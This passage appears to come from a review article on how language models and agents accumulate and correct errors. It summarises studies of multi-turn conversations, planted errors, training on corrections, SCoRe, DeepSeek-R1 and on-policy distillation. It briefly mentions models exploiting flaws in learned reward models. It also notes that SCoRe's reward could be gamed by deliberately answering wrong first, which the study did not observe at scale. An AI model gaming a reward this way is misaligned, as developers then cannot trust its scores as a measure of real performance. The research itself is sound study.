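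Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three tests that were more realistic, in which AI agents use tools to carry out tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation). These are rough estimates because it is often unclear which steps in such tasks count as mistakes.

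### A counter that stays ten too high

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger to fill in. For each new record, the model copied a code, added two numbers and wrote down how many records it had processed so far. In the basic test, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps (20 runs of 400).

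Serval then changed one count in the model's own history, at about step 100, to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new count was exactly one higher than the last, so the model would get a perfect score under the method Sinha and colleagues used, even though its final answer was wrong in every run.

All 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps when a message giving the exact count came before each later record. A single reminder was less reliable in another test, where Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the count go wrong in most runs. One reminder after the first error permanently corrected the count in four of 15 runs. In four others, the count was right for a while and then went wrong again, and in five the reminder had no visible effect. The other two runs recovered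 only briefly or ended too soon to tell. With an exact reminder before every record, none of 20 runs went wrong.

The test used one small model on one artificial task, and the instructions were in effect to continue from its previous count. The reminders also came from a program that already had the right answer. Still, the test gives a clear example of an error that would last indefinitely even if p were perfect from then on.

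### Wrong turns in conversation

People often explain what they want a piece at a time, so a model may commit to an answer before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their coauthors (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. One problem is to work out how long a child needs to make 60 snowballs. The user first asks how long it will take, then mentions that the child makes 20 an hour, and only later adds that two melt every 15 minutes.

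Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% with complete instructions to 65% when the instructions came in pieces over a conversation. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, performance stayed at 95% of its original level, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then kept relying on it. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models that take a wrong turn do not recover.

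Here the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, declined about as much as other models. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In the running-sum task, each turn contained everything the model needed for the next step, whereas here the model had to detect that its earlier answer was based on a guess.

Repeating all the facts at the end recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with complete instructions, 59% in conversation and 77% when a final message restated everything. After that message, the model had all the information, but its earlier attempts were still in the text.

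In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, rather than to a lack of ability. The two accounts overlap, because a misread request is also an early mistake that the model builds on.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by replaying conversations with the same user messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They used five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Over 2,973 conversations, the replacement raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's earlier replies therefore explain only a small part of its difficulties on average, and they sometimes contain useful work.

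In some conversations, though, a single reply made the result worse. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and blanked out one reply at a time. In 64% of them, removing at least one reply improved the result, although most single removals made no difference. That figure probably overstates how often a reply was harmful, because each conversation got several new attempts and some would have gone better by chance. In a check on one model, removing replies helped more than simply trying again.

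*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Most became less accurate in conversation, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In programming, each new request can break code that already works. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that six models lost some previously correct behaviour on 40% to 73% of tasks over eight turns, and that later turns rarely restored it.

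### Longer tasks and errors outside the text

Despite this, models can complete much longer tasks than they used to. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting the final sum right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not do more than six.

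The p^t formula can fit such numbers if the error rate is low enough. An 80% success rate over 2,176 steps requires about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Because the half-life grows about tenfold when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, two models that score almost the same on a short test can differ greatly on a long one.

Later figures come from practical work rather than calculation. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task coding agents complete unsupervised doubles about every six months. If the formula held, agents would have to halve their rate of uncorrected errors equally often to keep up that pace. They could do so by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and task length alone does not show which.

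For an agent, the text is only part of the state. If it books the wrong restaurant, the booking exists whether or not the conversation mentions it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong value during a planning task. They restored each situation and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When they added a truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next entries right, compared with 51% after an empty note of the same length. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unaltered history.

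Cleaning up the text helps in the running-sum task because the only error is in the text. In the planning task, the false history contained the right answer but hid that something still needed fixing. The agent may have read its history as a list of finished work, but Pakhomov and colleagues could not rule out that the note helped partly because it appeared to come from the user.

### Which errors a model absorbs

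An error's effect fades when later text does not depend on it. After a misspelled word or an awkward phrase, the rest of the passage usually still makes clear what should come next. This is probably why the small model He and colleagues tested could return to readable prose after a jumbled paragraph. Modern models have little trouble with such slips, so a formula that treats every odd token as an unrecoverable error greatly overstates the danger.

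A wrong fact, plan or running total is different because the model uses it to produce what follows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that pick the wrong column in a table or misdiagnose a fault and then treat the result as settled. Their later steps can be consistent with each other and still wrong. When problems appear, the agents tend to fix the latest symptom instead of going back to the assumption that caused it. *Locating Hidden Failures* also finds that errors of reasoning and planning most often cause a run to fail.

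Extra attempts don't necessarily help either. *LEAD* (2026) points out that if a model consistently gets one step wrong, a majority vote across attempts will give the same wrong answer, however reliable the model is on the other steps. The vote would mostly cancel out independent slips.

Whether the model notices the error also matters. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival game, most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected an action or something visibly went wrong, though often after much trial and error. They did worse with details they had read early on and later overlooked, because nothing reminded them. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models can often fix a mistake once they know where it is. A model gets that kind of signal when its program fails to run, but not when it puts a wrong birth year in a well-written biography.

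## Does human text show how to recover from errors?

When a driver drifts off-centre and steers back, the camera records both movements, but a writer who notices a mistake usually deletes it, so the published article contains neither the mistake nor the repair. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest that this is why language models seldom correct a mistake right after making it. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes web text as a compressed record of its authors' thinking, most of which they never write down.

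Finished prose therefore fits the careful-expert premise even better than driving does, but people also publish plenty of unfinished text. An encyclopedia article's edit history keeps the wrong version along with the corrected one. A meeting transcript includes both the slip and the "sorry, I meant Tuesday" that follows. In a forum thread, one person posts a faulty solution and another points out the mistake.

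*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a search for passages where people reconsider something in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Developers often use this collection in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The researchers listed phrases such as "Wait, actually..." and looked for similar text. Many of the matches came from forum threads. In one, a user asks whether a calculation about a biased coin is right, a second user replies that the first has swapped the chances of heads and tails, and the first thanks them. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to reconsider from conversations like this, though they add that forums are a common source in OpenWebMath anyway.

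Such passages are still a small part of human text. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had a language model classify 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections. Even in these documents, the writers rarely checked a result or abandoned a failing approach on the page.

In a thread, the person who corrects a mistake is usually not the person who made it. A model that learns from threads may therefore become better at correcting other people than at correcting itself.

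### The same mistake from two speakers

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured that difference by planting the same wrong answer in one of two places. For an external error, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. For an internal error, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer begins the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model explains at some length that the answer is 2 when the 3 is in the user's message, but adds nothing after it when the 3 is in its own reply.

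The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school word problems with an error written into the worked solution, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that other models had really made. A model scores a point if it still reaches the right final answer. The blind spot compares the two scores:

blind spot = 1 − (score after internal errors) / (score after external errors)

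On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, reached the right answer after 65.2% of external errors but only 1.9% of internal ones. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. A model that recovered from both kinds at the same rate would have a blind spot of zero, even if that rate were low, because the formula is meant to leave out mistakes that the model lacks the knowledge to fix.

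The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before they answer. It varied widely, and was only 18% for Qwen2.5-7B on the trivial questions. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's.

Tsui then added a single word after the planted internal error and let the model continue. The table shows the non-reasoning models' average scores as percentages.

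| | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Internal error, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Internal error, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Internal error, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| External error | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

The word "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to make most of these corrections.

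The two conditions differ in more than who made the mistake. When the error is external, the model starts a new turn, and a user who states an answer seems to invite a comment on it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating them. They always told the model to check the reasoning so far. In the baseline, the wrong claim appeared only in the model's own earlier thoughts. The other versions also repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model explicitly reject the claim significantly more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

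Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, however it is labeled. In a check on one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gain to separating the claim from the surrounding text and part to the label itself. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Tsui scored final answers, so the two papers measure different kinds of correction.

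### What polished examples leave out

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to predict selected example responses. Tsui blames the blind spot on those examples. People who write or rate them prefer polished answers, and synthetic examples reflect the same preference.

To check this, Tsui counted how often seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on", appeared in eight fine-tuning datasets. In five common datasets for ordinary models, the median response contained none and the 95th-percentile response contained one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

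Those counts exaggerate the contrast. Reasoning models write much longer responses, which contain more of almost every word, and "but" often has nothing to do with correcting a mistake. The median was also zero in s1K-1.1, a small dataset made for training reasoning models.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from one of the reasoning datasets, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The tests were about maths but more than 98% of the training examples were not, so the training is very unlikely to have worked by teaching the model arithmetic.

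On the word problems, the score after internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but the score after external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The lower external score also reduces the blind spot, which was published as 34.7% but would be 44.3% with the old external score. Most of the improvement is real, but the model also became somewhat worse at correcting users.

Tsui also calculated the average difference between Llama's activity at the last token of internal errors and of external ones. Subtracting three times this difference while Llama processed its own error raised its score on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

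Correction markers by themselves are also poor evidence that a model is correcting errors. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that small models quickly pick up reflective wording as a surface feature of style from about 8,000 long reasoning examples. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models mostly confirm their answers when they reconsider them, although training on passages of reconsideration still helps. Conversely, in an experiment in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a maths test from 52.0% to 77.4% without making words like "wait" and "recheck" noticeably more frequent.

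### Before any fine-tuning

If pretraining supplies the ability to correct errors, models should have it before anyone fine-tunes them. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested this on 40 saved versions of the open model OLMo-2 from different points in its pretraining. Each version received worked solutions with a planted error, followed by "Wait," and continued from there. The problems came from six sets covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge.

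In 231 of the 240 combinations of version and problem set, the model recovered at least once. This is weak evidence, since one success in hundreds of problems could be a lucky guess. The trend is stronger evidence. The model recovered more often when more computing had gone into pretraining, with an average correlation of 0.76 between its score and the logarithm of the computing used.

The versions of OLMo-2 also recovered without "Wait,", but mostly by reaching the right answer without mentioning the error. This suggests that open self-correction was weak to begin with, rather than destroyed by polished fine-tuning data. It seems more likely that the model learned much of the ability in pretraining and that the usual fine-tuning examples did not train it to use that ability on its own answers.

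The blind spot is also only partial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes ordinary models that corrected some planted errors partway through an answer, with remarks such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". The errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every tested model except the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

### Planted errors and a model's own

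Current models are unlikely to write that 1 + 1 makes 3. Planted errors like this one show whether a model uses knowledge it has, but a model's own errors often occur where it lacks the knowledge it needs.

Tsui therefore also collected mistakes that three small models had made in their own answers and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Without the hardest competition problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of the mistakes from one of the sources. These rates are a lower limit on the share of their own errors that the models knew enough to fix. The models may not have known how to fix the rest, or moving the mistakes may not have been enough to prompt a correction. Either way, the 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often a model could have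 corrected itself in ordinary use.

The saved versions of OLMo-2 also had more difficulty recovering from their own errors. In 154 of 240 combinations, they recovered from at least one, and more pretraining improved recovery less consistently. The test was bound to be hard because the researchers had kept only problems that every version of the same size got wrong.

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models corrected the smallest share of its own mistakes. A DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. This is probably because the DeepSeek model made few errors that were easy for it to fix. Detecting an error also didn't guarantee correcting it. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only about a third as many.

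### Training on mistakes from the start

Ye and colleagues put corrections into the pretraining data. They had a program generate school-style word problems, in which each step of the solution works out one quantity from earlier ones. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before knowing the values it depends on. The program inserted these false starts into the solutions at random, each followed by a marker that means "go back" and then by the correct step.

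The models trained on problems with up to 15 operations and were then tested on problems with as many as 23. In one version of the hardest test, a model pretrained on flawless solutions got 78.3% right. A model pretrained with a 50% chance of a false start before each step got 94.5%, despite seeing fewer problems (Ye and colleagues kept the total amount of text the same).

This training does not necessarily teach a model to make false starts. Suppose that a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and half of the training examples begin with a wrong one. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still pick a correct one. With a false-start rate of 20%, the trained models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

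Recognising a mistake was much easier than repairing it. A small add-on read the internal activity of a model trained only on flawless solutions and predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. Ye and colleagues used these predictions to discard suspect steps and let the model try again. Retrying raised accuracy only from 78% to 80% in another version of the hardest test, whereas pretraining on corrections raised it to 95%.

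They then asked whether the corrections could come later. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems from the first comparison, this time with a false-start rate of 20%.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on flawless solutions | 78.3% |
| The same, then LoRA fine-tuning on corrections | 59.4% to 78.3% |
| The same, then full fine-tuning on corrections | 88.6% |
| Pretraining on corrections | 88.3% |

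LoRA did not beat the original model on these problems in any of the 14 settings Ye and colleagues tried. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, worked, but it needed as much text as pretraining had. They conclude that developers should include corrections in pretraining, and they strongly discourage leaving them for fine-tuning.

This seems to contradict Tsui, who got a large effect from LoRA and 5,306 examples. But the models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned had been pretrained only on flawless synthetic solutions, while Llama had been pretrained on a large part of the web, including forum threads. Light fine-tuning may be able to bring out an unused ability that a model gained in pretraining, but not to create a new one. That would explain both results, though the two experiments also differ in model size, type of error and testing method, and nobody has varied only the pretraining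 data.

A similar result comes from protein sequencing, where the data contains no natural corrections. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) describes models that identify the sequence of amino acids in a protein fragment. When the researchers included errors and a special correction marker in pretraining, accuracy improved for all nine species they tested. When they added these only in fine-tuning, accuracy hardly changed and the models never used the marker.

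### Writing the corrections back in

Outside synthetic data, mistakes rarely come with the right correction attached. Ye and colleagues tried an easily made substitute, fake mistakes that name a quantity from later in the same solution. Some of these are not mistakes, since certain steps can come in either order. Adding them at a rate of 10% raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 78.3% to 88.3%, but a rate of 50% reduced it to 54.7%.

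Later projects have tried this with ordinary text. In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained models to write a passage and then add instructions for editing it, such as which words to replace. Robinson created the training examples by damaging web text at random, removing repeated phrases for the model to restore, and asking GPT-5 Mini to propose edits. Given damaged passages, the largest model produced a usable set of edits 90.5% of the time and brought the text closer to the original in 53.4% of cases, but restored the original exactly in only 5.3%. It was also about 1.9% worse at predicting ordinary text than a model trained without edits.

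The small models in *Reviser* (2026) write by moving a cursor, typing and deleting. When the researchers inserted a repeated token as if the model had just typed it, models trained to correct themselves deleted it immediately with a probability of about 0.85. A model trained without self-correction never deleted any inserted mistake. Yet the self-correcting models' finished texts were no less repetitive.

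Other researchers add the reasoning that documents leave out, rather than the mistakes. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model writes reasoning that might lead from one part of a document to the next, and the researchers insert it between the parts. Training on these longer documents improved prediction of new text more than training on rephrased copies did. Some of that gain may come from the knowledge of the model that wrote the insertions.

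Gandhi and colleagues came closest to using corrections that people had written. They first trained two models of the same size with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B, which already tended to check its work and abandon failed attempts, reached about 60% accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely did either, reached about 30%.

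They then selected mathematical web pages that contained this kind of behaviour and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama roughly matched Qwen's improvement under the same reinforcement learning. It improved much less after pretraining on the same amount of text from pages with little checking or backtracking, rewritten in the same way. In a related test, synthetic puzzle solutions that ended in a wrong answer prepared Llama just as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same habits.

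## Can fine-tuning add the missing corrections?

Pretraining text contains some corrections, but few in which writers catch their own mistakes. To make a model do this more often, a developer can fine-tune it on written corrections, reward it when its own attempts succeed, or have a stronger model judge what it writes. A major difference between these methods is whose mistakes the model learns from.

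### Copying corrections

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash competition math problems from the MATH dataset. After each answer, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. On 500 test problems, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because the model changed far more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

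They then fine-tuned it on corrections from two sources. For STaR, they kept the model's own attempts in which a wrong first answer led to a right second one. For Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a separately written right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes. The table gives percentages of all test problems.

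| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Pair-SFT had the best result, gaining 1.8 points, or nine problems, between the first and second attempts. It did better than the model without fine-tuning mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected hardly any more wrong answers. When the training data also included examples in which both answers were right, the model never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Repeating the first answer fits such examples well, just as repeating the last action fits most frames of a car waiting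 at a red light. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

The Pair-SFT model was also tested during training on two sets of first attempts. The original model wrote one set before training began, and the model being trained wrote the other. As training went on, the model corrected more of the original model's attempts, including slightly more on problems held out of training, but it became worse at correcting its own.

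A similar experiment with code showed the same pattern. After Pair-SFT, the model could repair 59.8% of the faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, up from 47.3%. But when it had to revise its own programs on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, its accuracy fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second.

A model can learn to fix one set of mistakes but not its own because fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes, so the training data corrects the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. Pair-SFT hardly changed accuracy on first attempts, so even if the mistakes left after training are harder, that can't explain much of the difference.

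Planted errors in general are probably also easier for a model to detect than its own errors. A model tends to write steps to which it assigns a high probability, so its own mistakes usually still look likely when it rereads them. A planted error is more often a step the model would not have written. Tsui measured the effect of fine-tuning on 5,306 traces with planted errors, so that result doesn't show how many of its own errors the model would have corrected.

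Fine-tuning on fresh mistakes is not enough either. Kumar and colleagues ran STaR for three rounds, and the model still either turned many right answers into wrong ones or changed very little.

### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar and colleagues therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The current model writes every first attempt, so it trains on its own mistakes. Let r₁ be 1 if the first attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second attempt.

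Rewarding only the second attempt did not teach the model to correct itself. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can get full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct its first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), makes the second strategy less attractive in two stages. Stage one rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first:

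r₂ − β × (divergence of first attempts from the original model's)

With β large, the model can't raise its reward by improving the first attempt, so it has to make the second one different. Stage two rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

If α is 2, the reward is 3 for changing a wrong answer to a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A lighter penalty for moving away from the original model still applies to both attempts. A model could therefore increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. But first attempts on MATH improved during training, so the model did not do this on a large scale.

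The next table compares SCoRe with the untrained models, again in percentages of all problems. The model for HumanEval was Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| | MATH, untrained | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, untrained | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Second attempt right | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Wrong made right | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Right made wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |

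Kumar and colleagues summarise this as gains in self-correction of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. These figures compare the change in accuracy between attempts before and after training. On MATH, that change went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. SCoRe had fewer wrong answers left to correct, though, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with about 10% for the untrained model. On HumanEval, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

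Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts is a stronger baseline, scoring 61.8% on MATH with one attempt. SCoRe's second attempt was only 2.6 points better, or 13 problems. But the model trained on single attempts lost 2.4 points when it tried to correct itself, so it had learned to solve problems but not to revise its answers. Removing stage one or the bonus roughly halved SCoRe's gain between attempts, although these differences also amount to only about ten problems.

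SCoRe also made better use of extra computing. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested only one round of correction, so they don't know whether a third attempt would help.

### Rewarding only the final answer

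Later reasoning models learned to correct themselves without any reward for correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to write its reasoning and then an answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the layout followed the instructions.

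For each question, the program collected 16 answers and scored each one relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct layout. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in a right answer more likely, so if a right answer contains a false step, the word "wait" and a repair, all three become more likely. But the same false step will usually also appear in wrong answers, and training on those makes it less likely again, while a successful repair appears mainly in right answers. Training therefore makes successful corrections more likely, even though nobody has labelled any.

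During training, the average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. These changes don't prove that the model was correcting itself. Sinha and colleagues' tests of the Qwen3 thinking models are better evidence that reasoning models can recover from their mistakes.

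Reinforcement learning may be strengthening an ability that pretraining already supplied. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a finding that models showed self-reflection at epoch 0, before this training began. Gandhi and colleagues' puzzle experiment also suggests that a model benefits more from reinforcement learning if it already checks its work.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Korean, in which they reason less well than in English. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on Korean maths problems by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. The researchers then gave the trained models 100 wrong solutions from each of two problem sets. In five of the six combinations of model and problem set, the models corrected themselves 2% to 10% of the time, and in the sixth they did so 29% of the time.

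The researchers then fine-tuned neurons that respond to Korean, using worked corrections that began in English and gradually switched to Korean. After that, reinforcement learning became much more effective. They conclude that the fine-tuning connected Korean questions to reasoning ability the models already had in English. The result fits a general limit of outcome rewards, which can't strengthen successful corrections if none of the 16 answers contains one.

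The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek used rules and test programs for this stage because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit flaws in learned reward models. Mathematics answers and programs are easy to check this way, but biographies and advice are not.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives a model feedback on every token of its answer, whereas a single mark for a long answer doesn't show where it went wrong. The student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, compares this to a chess coach who grades every move of a student's own games. The company names DAgger as an inspiration, since both methods use an expert's judgement of states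 the learner has reached.

The penalty for each token is

ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

Suppose pens come in packs of three, a pack costs two euros, and the question is how much 12 pens cost. The right answer is eight euros, but the student writes "12 × 2 = 24". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
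| 12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| × | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the multiplication sign, where the student should have divided. The wrong answer, 24, gets a tiny reward because it follows from "12 × 2 =". In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer.

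If the penalty is averaged over everything the student might write at one point, weighted by the student's own probabilities, the result is the reverse KL divergence. This is a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when they agree. If the student's only alternative to "×" is "÷", with a probability of 0.40 against the teacher's 0.97, the average is

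0.60 × ln(0.60/0.03) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.97) ≈ 1.44

Ordinary distillation, in which the student copies text by the teacher, weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities and uses the teacher's prefixes.

In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token's penalty affects only that token, so the multiplication sign gets no extra penalty for the wrong answer it leads to. The method therefore mainly teaches the student to avoid the mistake. It teaches recovery only if the teacher assigns a high probability to a correction after "12 × 2 = 24". Even then, a student that never writes "wait" during training never gets a direct reward for it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that supervised fine-tuning can introduce new tokens, whereas methods based on reverse KL select among behaviors the student already sometimes produces.

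The company first fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B-Base on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts and nine to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%. In a separate comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, on-policy distillation scored 74.4% after 1,800 hours of processor time, and reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920 hours.

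On-policy distillation also restored abilities that other training had damaged. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on a mixture of company documents and chat, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original version raised the score to 83%, and the model retained what it had learned from the documents.

These savings are large, but none of the tests measures how many of its own mistakes the student corrects. A higher AIME score could come entirely from making fewer mistakes in the first place.

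### Letting the expert finish the job

A coding agent can work for dozens of turns, reading files, running tests and editing code, so an early mistake can affect a lot of later work. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, first measured how far such agents drift from the expert they imitate. They trained two student models on runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then converted the history of each student and expert run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. After about ten turns, the students' histories moved further and further from the expert's. Part of this distance may reflect different but equally good approaches rather than mistakes.

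One remedy is to let the student model start the task and have the expert model take over at a random turn, no later than the thirtieth. The expert receives the student's whole history, with no indication that another model wrote the earlier steps. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then took over, found the bug and fixed it.

The researchers keep a run only if the finished code passes its tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part of the run. *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer) lists this check among the method's advantages over DAgger, which asks the expert for one action at a time and so has no finished program to test. Unlike on-policy distillation, the method also works when the expert's token probabilities are unavailable.

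The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and a student with 32 billion parameters.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
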